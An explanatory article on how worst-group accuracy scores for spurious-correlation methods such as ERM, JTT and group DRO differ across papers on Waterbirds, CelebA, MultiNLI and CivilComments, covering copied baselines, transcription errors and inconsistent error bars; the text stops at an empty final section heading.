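# Reproducibility of worst-group accuracy results on spurious-correlation benchmarks

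## Worst-group accuracy, the main benchmarks and the methods compared on them

Worst-group accuracy is a score for classifiers, the machine-learning models that sort inputs such as photographs or sentences into categories. A researcher divides the test examples into groups, measures the model's accuracy on each group, and reports the lowest figure. This exposes failures that an average hides. Models learn to use whatever goes with the right answer in their training data, even when it is irrelevant. If nearly all the training photographs of seabirds show the sea, a model can get most of them right by detecting water. It will then fail on a gull in a forest, but such photographs are rare, so its average accuracy barely changes.

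The background in this example is a *spurious attribute*, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Researchers have proposed many training methods to stop models relying on such attributes, and they usually rank the methods by worst-group accuracy on a few public datasets. Published scores for the same method on the same dataset can differ by more than the gain reported for a new method. Much of this difference comes from details of set-up that look minor.

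### Groups and the score

Most later work follows a pattern from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each example has an input $x$, a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, and a *group* is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the attribute. Two labels and two attribute values make four groups. For a model $f$ and a group $g$ with $n_g$ test examples,

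$$\text{acc}_g(f) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\ \text{acc}_g(f).$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The model receives only $x$ at test time, but the evaluator also needs $a$ to identify each example's group.

Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of the per-group accuracies, so each model's score depends on only one group. That group can differ between models and is not necessarily the one with the fewest training examples.

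### The four benchmarks

Four datasets carry most of the comparisons.

| Benchmark | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | blond or not | male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation word present or absent | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) |
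| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | about 1,000 (toxic, "other religions") |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasting them onto oceans, lakes, bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they put 95 percent of waterbirds on water and 95 percent of landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, they split each type of bird evenly between water and land, because otherwise the rare combinations would have had too few images to measure accuracy on.

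CelebA consists of celebrity portraits and includes attribute labels for them. About 24 percent of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2 percent of the men, so a model can use gender to predict hair color.

Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model must predict whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. In the training set, 76 percent of pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30 percent of the rest. This is a milder problem than the one in Waterbirds, since only about 7 percent of the pairs contain a negation word.

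CivilComments consists of online comments that crowdworkers rated for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Classifiers trained on such data tend to flag harmless comments that mention one of these identities. The usual version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that face data unlike their training data. This version combines each identity with each of the two labels, toxic and non-toxic, to get 16 groups. The groups overlap, since a comment can mention both women and Christians. A comment that mentions no identity is in none of the groups. The smallest-group figure in the table is an estimate based on that group's share of the test comments, about 0.4 percent, because the training data have similar proportions.

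### A worked example

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, give the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model on each Waterbirds group:

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% |

Weighting each accuracy by the size of its training group gives

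$$\frac{3498 \times 99.3 + 1057 \times 96.3 + 184 \times 73.3 + 56 \times 72.6}{4795} = 97.3,$$

which is the average accuracy in the paper's main results. The worst-group accuracy is 72.6. A model that missed every single waterbird on land would still average about 96.5, which is why nobody can judge these models by the average.

Accuracy on landbirds on water is 0.7 points higher than on waterbirds on land, the worst group. A method that improved accuracy only on waterbirds on land could therefore raise worst-group accuracy by at most that much, because landbirds on water would then be the worst group.

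*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) both print the group counts with waterbirds and landbirds swapped, wrongly listing 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water. Weighting the same four accuracies by those counts gives an average of 95.8.

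### The methods

*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the baseline, is ordinary training. It adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average loss over the training set, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$, where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. Every example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2 percent of the weight. On these benchmarks, researchers usually start from a network pretrained on general data, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

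*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) replaces the average over all examples with the average loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

Here $n_g$ counts training examples, each of which needs a group label. Training only on the worst group at each step is unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues keep a running weight $q_g$ for every group. At each step the algorithm draws an example, multiplies its group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the parameters in proportion to $q_g$. Groups with high loss gain weight and so have more influence on the updates. The step size $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights change.

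A large network can fit every training example perfectly, which leaves no training loss in any group for group DRO's weights to act on. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent with both ERM and group DRO under standard settings. Group DRO beat ERM only when they kept the network from fitting perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping early. They also tried a variant that adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with $C$ a constant to tune, because small groups lose more accuracy between training and test. Published "group DRO" scores may or may not include this adjustment.

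*Just Train Twice* (JTT) does without group labels in training. It first trains an ERM model for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data) and collects the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the same data, with each of those examples repeated $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times. A briefly trained model should learn the spurious attribute first, so its mistakes should come largely from the groups where that attribute misleads. This roughly held on Waterbirds, where Liu and colleagues found that the error set contained 87.5 percent of the waterbirds on land. That group made up 19 percent of the error set, compared with 1.2 percent of the training data. They chose 60 epochs for the first model and $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 100$ on Waterbirds, and one epoch and $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 50$ on CelebA.

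*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps an ERM network and replaces only its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction. They fit the new layer, a logistic regression, on a small subset of the validation data with the same number of examples from every group. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. They replace only the last layer because ERM seems to learn the right features but weight them badly. In one test, their ERM model scored 73.8 percent on the worst group of ordinary Waterbirds images and 93.7 percent after they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray.

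*Group balancing* is the simplest remedy. It gives every group equal weight and otherwise leaves training unchanged. Subsampling cuts each group to the size of the smallest, which on Waterbirds leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws from each group with equal probability, so the same 56 images of waterbirds on land are repeated often. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that reweighted models often peaked early and then got worse, while subsampled models remained stable over long training. Both methods need group labels for the training set, although versions that balance only the classes do not.

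### Model selection

Each method has *hyperparameters*, settings that are not learned during training, such as the learning rate, the strength of the penalty on large parameters or JTT's $\lambda_{\text{up}}$. *Model selection* means choosing these settings and the stopping epoch by a score on validation data. For example, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method and dataset and kept the combination and epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

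Computing that score requires group labels for the validation set, so methods that need no group labels in training usually still need some for tuning. Liu and colleagues found that JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7 percent on Waterbirds and 81.1 on CelebA when tuned for worst-group accuracy, but only 62.5 and 40.6 when tuned for average accuracy. In CelebA, blond men are under 1 percent of the training images, so in data with the same proportions, raising accuracy on them from 40 to 80 percent adds only about a third of a percentage point to the average. The settings that achieve this lose far more accuracy on other images (JTT averages 88.0 percent on CelebA, ERM 95.6), so tuning for average accuracy rules them out.

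Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that, across seven methods and four benchmarks, selecting models by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

The number of group labels can be small. JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed high when Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to a tenth of its size, 119 images, but dropped to 76.0 percent at a twentieth. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, may be a partial alternative. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that this works surprisingly well.

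Waterbirds results probably overstate the performance of every method compared here. The validation set has as many waterbirds on land as on water, which would not be true of one split off at random from the training data. Sagawa and colleagues note this difference and expect model selection by worst-group accuracy to be harder and noisier on a skewed validation set.

Even the ERM baseline depends on this choice. Liu and colleagues selected their ERM model by worst-group validation accuracy, while Kirichenko and colleagues list their ERM model as using no group labels at all.

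### Conventions that differ between papers

Average accuracy on Waterbirds is usually an average of the group accuracies weighted by each group's share of the training set, not the raw share of test images that a model gets right. Sagawa and colleagues weight it this way, as in the sum above, because the test set has an artificial mix of groups, and many later papers do the same. The raw share for that model would be between 84 and 87 percent, because the test set splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds. A model will seem far worse in a paper that reports the raw share.

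Worst-group studies use a custom split of MultiNLI because the standard one hides the test labels behind an online leaderboard, so researchers cannot compute test accuracy for each group. The standard split also puts about 90 percent of the data in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data, shuffled it and divided it 50-20-30 into training, validation and test sets. Average accuracies on their split are therefore not comparable with ordinary MultiNLI results.

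Group definitions vary most on CivilComments. The *WILDS* score is the minimum accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, but group DRO was published for groups that do not overlap, so researchers train it on four coarse groups and test on the 16. The four groups differ between papers. *WILDS* crosses the label with mentions of Black identity, while Liu and colleagues cross it with mentions of any identity. Some papers also change the test groups. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, by Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, uses four coarse groups for both training and evaluation, and *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) builds its four from the Black identity alone. A minimum over four broad groups is a different quantity from a minimum over 16 narrow ones, but both are called worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. Recent papers such as *Bulk-Calibrated Credal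 Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still use the 16 groups.

The number after the plus-or-minus sign also means different things in different papers. Sagawa and colleagues report a *binomial standard deviation*, the uncertainty in one model's accuracy that comes from having finitely many test examples. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report a *seed standard deviation*, the spread over five training runs that differ only in their *seed*, the number that fixes random choices such as initialization and data order. Neither standard deviation includes the variation measured by the other. For group DRO on Waterbirds, the binomial standard deviation is 1.1 points and the seed standard deviation is 3.4.

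### Three questions about reproducibility

"Reproducible" has no settled meaning. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, calls it "a confused terminology" and defines three degrees of it. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, explain these as getting a similar outcome, reaching the same analysis from a different outcome, or reaching only the same interpretation. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) instead divides it into technical, statistical and conceptual replicability. These schemes do not match exactly, but they all distinguish getting the same number from reaching the same conclusion.

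The minimum requirement for reproducibility is that the original code gives the same number when rerun on the original data with the original settings, perhaps with a different seed. Semmelrock and colleagues point out that such a rerun will repeat any mistake in the code or data.

One test of reproducibility is whether a new implementation gives the same worst-group accuracy. Someone else writes the method from its description, or moves it into a shared code base, and runs their own hyperparameter search. Implementations can then differ in small choices, such as the step size $\eta_q$ in group DRO, which Liu and colleagues kept at the default of 0.01 and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues fixed at 0.1.

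The conclusion to be reproduced is usually a comparison, such as "JTT beats ERM", so it can fail when either score changes. On Waterbirds, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got 85.6 percent with JTT, close to the original 86.7, but their ERM baseline reached 85.5, leaving JTT with almost no advantage. A conclusion can also hold when a score does not reproduce. On MultiNLI, their reweighting baseline scored almost five points higher than the one in Sagawa and colleagues' paper, but group DRO still beat it by more than eight points.

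Many published comparisons test none of this because they use a *copied baseline*, a figure taken from an earlier paper without a rerun. Liu and colleagues compared JTT on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI with group DRO scores copied from Sagawa and colleagues, which included group adjustments. The earlier paper did not cover CivilComments, so Liu and colleagues trained their own group DRO model for it, without the adjustments.

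## How published figures for the same method differ

Published worst-group accuracies for ERM on Waterbirds include 63.7, 64.9, 69.1, 72.6 and 85.5 percent, a range of 21.8 points. By comparison, recent papers present new methods as the best available based on leads of a point or less.

The five figures come from six papers: those by Sagawa and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, the 2021 rerun by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, and three recent papers that each propose a new method. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained vision-language model to steer a classifier toward the bird and away from the background. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) penalizes a classifier for relying on internal features that separate backgrounds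 rather than classes. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) corrects an ERM model's outputs along a few directions in its feature space where its errors concentrate.

### Six papers side by side

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, as printed. A dash means that the paper's main comparison has no such figure.

| Method | Source | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
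|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 (1.9) | 47.8 (3.7) | 66.4 (1.6) | – |
| ERM | Liu and colleagues | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| ERM | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| ERM | Liu, Liu and colleagues | 64.9 ± 1.5 | – | – | – |
| ERM | Park and colleagues | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 63.7 ± 1.1 |
| ERM | Gourabathina and colleagues | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 69.5 ± 0.3 | 63.2 ± 1.2 |
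| JTT | Liu and colleagues | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| JTT | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 |
| JTT | Liu, Liu and colleagues | 86.4 ± 1.0 | – | – | – |
| JTT | Gourabathina and colleagues | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 91.4 (1.1) | 88.9 (2.3) | 77.7 (1.4) | – |
| Group DRO | Liu and colleagues | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
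| Group DRO | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |
| Group DRO | Liu, Liu and colleagues | 87.2 ± 1.3 | – | – | – |
| Group DRO | Park and colleagues | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 89.0 ± 0.7 | 76.0 ± 0.7 | 70.6 ± 1.2 |
| Group DRO | Gourabathina and colleagues | 91.4 | 88.9 | 69.9 (misplaced) | 77.7 (misplaced) |

The rows for Gourabathina and colleagues come from their comparison that lets every method use all the group labels in the validation set. They also run a comparison without any group labels, where JTT falls to 71.2 on Waterbirds.

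The numbers after the scores differ in kind:

| Source | Runs behind a figure | Spread printed |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | one selected model | binomial standard deviation |
| Liu and colleagues | single value | none |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | five | seed standard deviation |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | no number in the table's caption | standard deviation |
| Park and colleagues | no number in the table's caption | ±, without a definition in the caption |
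| Gourabathina and colleagues | three for their own method | standard deviation, but none for copied JTT and group DRO |

### Where the figures agree

Published worst-group accuracy varies far more for ERM than for the methods meant to improve on it. ERM's scores span 21.8 percentage points on Waterbirds and 32.5 on CelebA, while the three distinct JTT figures for Waterbirds lie within 1.1 points of each other. Group reweighting also varies little on Waterbirds, at 88.0 percent in Sagawa and colleagues, 87.6 in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues and 89.3 in Liu, Liu and colleagues.

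JTT's apparent benefit on Waterbirds depends almost entirely on the ERM figure it is compared with. Its gain over ERM is 14.1 points in the original paper, 0.1 in the 2021 rerun and 21.5 in Liu, Liu and colleagues.

MultiNLI shows the opposite pattern, with the baseline's scores similar across papers and the new method's score changing. The first three papers report ERM worst-group accuracies of 66.4, 67.9 and 67.6, and the two independent group DRO figures from the same papers are 77.7 and 78.0. JTT drops from 72.6 to 67.5, which turns a gain of 4.7 points over ERM into a loss of 0.1.

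Seed variation could explain some of these differences. JTT scored 5.5 points lower on CelebA in the rerun than its original 81.1, but the rerun's seed standard deviation was 7.7, so an ordinary run could easily reach the original score. Group DRO's 91.4 on Waterbirds is 4.3 points above the rerun's mean, a little more than one seed standard deviation. JTT's drop on MultiNLI is 2.7 times the rerun's spread, so seed variation is a less likely explanation, although the original's spread is unknown. Seed variation cannot explain the difference between the ERM scores on CelebA, 47.2 and 79.7, which are almost nine standard deviations apart.

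These shifts undo the JTT paper's main claim. Liu and colleagues summarize their results as the share of the gap between ERM and group DRO that JTT closes:

$$\frac{\text{WGA}_{\text{JTT}} - \text{WGA}_{\text{ERM}}}{\text{WGA}_{\text{group DRO}} - \text{WGA}_{\text{ERM}}}.$$

The same calculation on the rerun's scores gives a very different answer.

| Scores from | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
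|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 75% | 81% | 48% | 95% | 75% |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 6% | −57% | −1% | 76% | 6% |

The share of the gap between ERM and group DRO that JTT recovers is unreliable when the gap is small. On Waterbirds, the rerun's gap was 1.6 points, less than group DRO's standard deviation across seeds, so the 6 percent recovery there is weak evidence about JTT. The small gap is still a finding, because the original paper reported one of 18.8 points. CivilComments is the only benchmark where JTT recovered most of the gap in both papers.

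JTT closes 75 percent of the gap according to the full paper's abstract, but 85 percent according to the abstract in an index of the conference proceedings. The 75 percent figure matches the paper's table. The choice of average does not explain the difference, since pooling the four benchmarks instead of averaging their ratios gives 78 percent.

### One paper, several baselines

A single paper can also report several figures for one method. Sagawa and colleagues report four worst-group accuracies for ERM on Waterbirds: 60.0 percent with standard settings, 21.3 percent with a strong penalty on large parameters, 6.7 percent with early stopping after a fixed number of epochs, and 63.7 percent after a larger search over settings. For group DRO they report five: 76.9, 84.6, 86.0, 90.5 and 91.4 percent.

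The low ERM figures are legitimate results from experiments that placed the same restrictions on both methods, but they would be poor baselines for other papers. Liu and colleagues copied the group DRO score from the larger search, which is the fair choice.

That score also includes the adjustment for small groups, which by itself raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% when the penalty on large parameters was strong.

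### Single values in the JTT paper

The main table in Liu and colleagues lists two accuracies for each of five methods on four benchmarks, and none of the 40 figures has an error bar. Six of the eight group DRO figures come from Sagawa and colleagues, who reported a standard deviation for each.

Liu and colleagues trained their own ERM models, which made JTT's reported gain smaller. If they too had copied the older ERM score, the gain on Waterbirds would have been 23.0 points instead of 14.1.

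Their follow-up experiments suggest how much a single figure can vary. When they retuned JTT on smaller validation sets, it scored 84.0 percent on Waterbirds with a fifth of the validation images and 86.9 percent with a tenth. Choosing settings on a different sample of images probably shifts the result by about three points, since halving the validation set is unlikely to have helped.

This affects how they interpret their other experiments. They replaced every example in JTT's error set with a random one from the same group, saw accuracy fall by 0.7 points, and concluded that the exact examples do not seem to matter. That conclusion is reasonable given such a small change, but comparing one pair of runs could also miss a real effect of a few points.

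In another test, they recomputed the error set during training instead of fixing it once. Accuracy was 77.1 percent with updates every 10 epochs, 72.1 with updates every 20, 86.8 every 30 and 88.6 every 50. They took this as evidence that the set should stay fixed. The two low scores support this conclusion, but the score for updates every 50 epochs is 1.9 points higher than that of standard JTT. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether occasional updates help.

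### The life of a copied figure

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 91.4 on Waterbirds appeared in 2019 with a binomial standard deviation of 1.1. The JTT paper in 2021 and Gourabathina and colleagues in 2026 gave the same figure without a standard deviation. JTT's own figure of 86.7, published in 2021, also reappeared in 2026.

Gourabathina and colleagues did not copy the ERM figure of 72.6 with the others, and instead list ERM at 69.1 ± 4.7. The 72.6 in their JTT row is JTT's score on MultiNLI, which happens to be the same number.

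The 69.1 is also a copied baseline. Park and colleagues credit it to Yang and colleagues' 2023 comparison. The two recent papers report exactly the same worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and standard deviations for both, which would be very unlikely if each had trained the model independently. Gourabathina and colleagues mark the row with an asterisk, which one caption defines as "reproduced or evaluated in our implementation". In an appendix, the asterisk instead refers to the benchmark code of Yang and colleagues. They also state there that they took many baseline results for the standard datasets from earlier work without recomputing them.

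Their Waterbirds column combines figures for ERM from 2023, JTT from 2021, group DRO from 2019 and their own method from 2026. JTT beats ERM by 17.6 points in that column, but no single experiment has measured that difference.

The average accuracies reported beside these scores are even less comparable. On Waterbirds, the averages for JTT (93.3 percent) and group DRO (93.5) weight each group by its share of the training set, while the 84.1 for ERM looks like the unweighted share of test images classified correctly. Comparing these figures makes both methods seem to improve the average by about nine points. With the weights, Liu and colleagues got 97.3 for ERM and 93.3 for JTT, so JTT lowered average accuracy by four points.

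Whether a method appears to beat a baseline can depend on which published baseline figure the paper copies. Park and colleagues report 91.2 percent for their method on Waterbirds, 12.6 points above the 78.6 for group DRO that they take from Yang and colleagues. Their method would trail by 0.2 points if they used the group DRO score of 91.4 from Sagawa and colleagues. They separately compare their method with a stronger, early-stopped version of group DRO from Izmailov and colleagues, but the main table has only the weaker one. On CelebA the choice would hardly matter, because the two group DRO scores are 89.0 and 88.9.

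Caveats are also easily lost when researchers copy only a row of scores. Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels does about as well on CivilComments as group DRO, the supposed upper bound.

### Errors in transcription

Copying also introduces mistakes. In an appendix table, Gourabathina and colleagues give group DRO a worst-group accuracy of 77.7 percent and an average accuracy of 81.4 percent on CivilComments, and 69.9 and 88.9 percent on MultiNLI. In the JTT paper, the two pairs are the other way around. That paper lists MultiNLI before CivilComments and the newer table reverses the order, so somebody probably copied the row without swapping the pairs. The JTT row in the same table is correct.

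A reader could have caught this from the average accuracy, because 88.9 percent on MultiNLI is implausible when no other method in that table averages more than 82.1 percent.

The swap makes the paper's method look better against group DRO on MultiNLI, and worse on CivilComments, than it is. The method scores 69.6 on MultiNLI, which looks about level with group DRO's misplaced 69.9 but is 8.1 points below the correct 77.7. On CivilComments it scores 72.9, which looks 4.8 points below group DRO but is 3.0 points above the correct 69.9.

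The same table has a second error, in the row for Diverse Prototypical Ensembles, a method that combines many simple classifiers on top of one network. Its worst-group accuracy is listed as higher than its average accuracy on three benchmarks: 89.8 versus 87.7 on CelebA, 82.2 versus 71.5 on CivilComments, and 81.3 versus 74.8 on MultiNLI. This is impossible on CelebA and MultiNLI, where every example belongs to exactly one group, because the average cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy. An earlier table in the paper lists 89.8, 82.2 and 81.3 as the method's average accuracies, so the two columns are almost certainly swapped in this row.

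None of this affects the new method's training or scores, but a researcher who copies from this table could report group DRO at 77.7 percent on CivilComments, about eight points above the scores that others have measured.

### Error bars with different meanings

Sagawa and colleagues report ERM's score on CelebA as 47.8 (3.7), and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report it as 79.7 ± 3.7. The matching 3.7s are a coincidence, because the first is a binomial standard deviation and the second is a standard deviation across seeds.

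Youbi Idrissi and colleagues attribute the standard deviation across seeds to data shuffling, data subsampling and the random initialization of the last layer. Every run starts from the same pretrained network, so the standard deviation does not reflect the choice of pretrained weights. It also leaves out the variation that would come from repeating the whole hyperparameter search.

The two later papers that copy the 2019 scores, by Liu and colleagues and by Gourabathina and colleagues, leave out the uncertainty. The 2019 paper gives binomial uncertainty in parentheses, and reprinting it with a plus-or-minus sign could make it look like variation across seeds.

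However, the newer paper makes a related mistake. The caption of its main comparison with full group information describes all results as means and standard deviations over three runs, but the JTT row repeats the 2021 values, which have no standard deviations. A reader who trusts the caption will take 86.7 for a three-run mean whose standard deviation was accidentally omitted.

Park and colleagues copied their baseline results, including the spreads, from three earlier papers. The ± 4.7 for ERM and the ± 0.2 for their own method on Waterbirds therefore come from different experiments, possibly with different numbers of runs and different rules for choosing settings. Their method may be far more stable than ERM, as these figures suggest, but establishing that would require running both under the same conditions.

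### Practice in three recent papers

The three papers from 2025 and 2026 are examples, too few to show how common any practice is in the field. All three report some measure of spread for their own method, which the JTT paper did not. They differ more in how they handle baselines.

Park and colleagues are the most open about copying results, using symbols in their tables to mark which rows come from which earlier paper, and on which benchmarks. Two rival methods, progressive data expansion and ElRep, both beat ERM by 7 to 29 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, where the scores come from the papers that proposed them. But neither beats ERM on MultiNLI or MetaShift (an image benchmark with shifting contexts), where Park and colleagues ran the methods themselves. Progressive data expansion scores 65.8 on MultiNLI against ERM's 66.8, and ElRep scores 72.1 on MetaShift against 82.6.

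The new benchmarks may suit these methods less well, or the methods may have needed more tuning. Progressive data expansion also did well in a third set of runs, on digits with misleading colors. Still, the pattern is a reason to distrust tables that use the inventors' own scores for some competing methods but not for others.

The same paper leaves out some weak results. For the colored digits, Park and colleagues state that they evaluate only methods with a worst-group accuracy above 70 percent. They keep ERM as a reference. ElRep, at 46.5 percent, appears in the first comparison but not in the later ones with stronger spurious correlations. A method that scores poorly under a mild correlation is unlikely to score well under a severe one, so the omission probably does not change the ranking, but readers cannot see how the method fails.

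Gourabathina and colleagues, by contrast, report very unstable results in full, including 36.9 ± 23.7 percent for a competing method on CivilComments. Their tuning was uneven, with 25 random hyperparameter settings listed for JTT and one each for ERM and group DRO. Their ERM score on CivilComments is 63.2 percent in two comparisons but 48.0 ± 7.5 percent in a third, where model selection may use the labels of only one identity. Because ERM had only one setting, changing the selection rule should have made little difference, so the lower score may come from their own run and the higher one may be copied or come from a differently trained model.

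Liu, Liu and colleagues do not mark any row of their Waterbirds table as copied or rerun. Unusually, they report that their method loses to JTT on the standard version of the benchmark, with 84.4 percent against 86.4. They also trained and tested an ERM model on the birds alone, with the backgrounds removed, and it reached 85.6 ± 0.4. Five of their baselines exceed this, which they take as a sign of "potential benchmark overfitting".

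That inference is weak because removing the background does not fix the shortage of waterbirds, which make up only 23 percent of the training set. A method that also balances the classes could legitimately beat the reference. Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM model reached 93.7 percent on images with gray backgrounds, so 85.6 percent is not a strict upper limit. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' ERM model scored 85.5 percent even with the backgrounds left in.

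The margins between new methods and their closest rivals are small compared with these differences in published figures. On Waterbirds, Park and colleagues' method scores 0.9 points higher than progressive data expansion. Gourabathina and colleagues' method scores 0.3 points higher than automatic feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer with more weight on poorly predicted examples. The standard deviation for automatic feature reweighting in that comparison is 1.1 points.

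### Gaps without causes

Two figures reported as worst-group accuracy may measure different quantities. Gourabathina and colleagues also test an ERM model on GRACE, a registry of heart patients. Its worst-group accuracy is 92.5 percent when the groups are combinations of age and sex, but 1.3 percent when each group is also divided by the true outcome, as in the standard definition. The model almost never predicts the rarer outcome, and this is hidden when groups mix the two outcomes.

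Even when papers use the same definition, readers cannot tell from the tables why two scores differ. Liu and colleagues trained ERM with Sagawa and colleagues' released code and tried the same three pairs of learning rate and penalty strength, but got 72.6 on Waterbirds instead of 63.7. They mention one deliberate change, a batch size of 64 instead of 128. That might explain the 8.9-point difference, but so might the random seed or the epoch at which each team stopped training. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues selected their best ERM model from a search over 50 settings, and it used a batch size of 4, so at least two things changed at once.

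The name "group DRO" is similarly ambiguous. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report 87.1 on Waterbirds, but the objective they give omits the adjustment for small groups used for the 91.4 result. They also used a different step size for the group weights.

A difference in optimizers may explain the five-point drop for JTT on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues got their best validation score by training the first model with plain stochastic gradient descent and the second with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used AdamW for their text models. The first model's mistakes determine which examples JTT repeats, so a different optimizer could give the second model quite different training data. It is unclear how much of the drop this explains, if any.

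## What happens when methods are rerun in one code base

When methods are rerun in one code base, they all use the same data preparation and starting network, which removes many of the differences that make published scores hard to compare. Four studies published between 2021 and 2026 did this, and the first three also gave every method the same number of tuning trials.

### Seven methods under one protocol

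Youbi Idrissi and colleagues implemented ERM, JTT, group DRO and four balancing methods, which subsample or reweight either groups or classes alone.

Each method was trained on each benchmark with 50 random hyperparameter combinations, five times per combination, for 7,000 runs in total. Models were selected by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Training lasted 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the two text benchmarks. The table gives the mean test result and the standard deviation across seeds.

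| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | no | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | no | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
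| Group reweighting | yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest mean worst-group accuracy across the four benchmarks, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three, it averages 81.3 percent, the same as group reweighting and 0.9 points below group subsampling. Among the methods that train without group labels, class reweighting beats JTT by 2.1 points on average and takes about half as long per epoch.

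### Testing the differences

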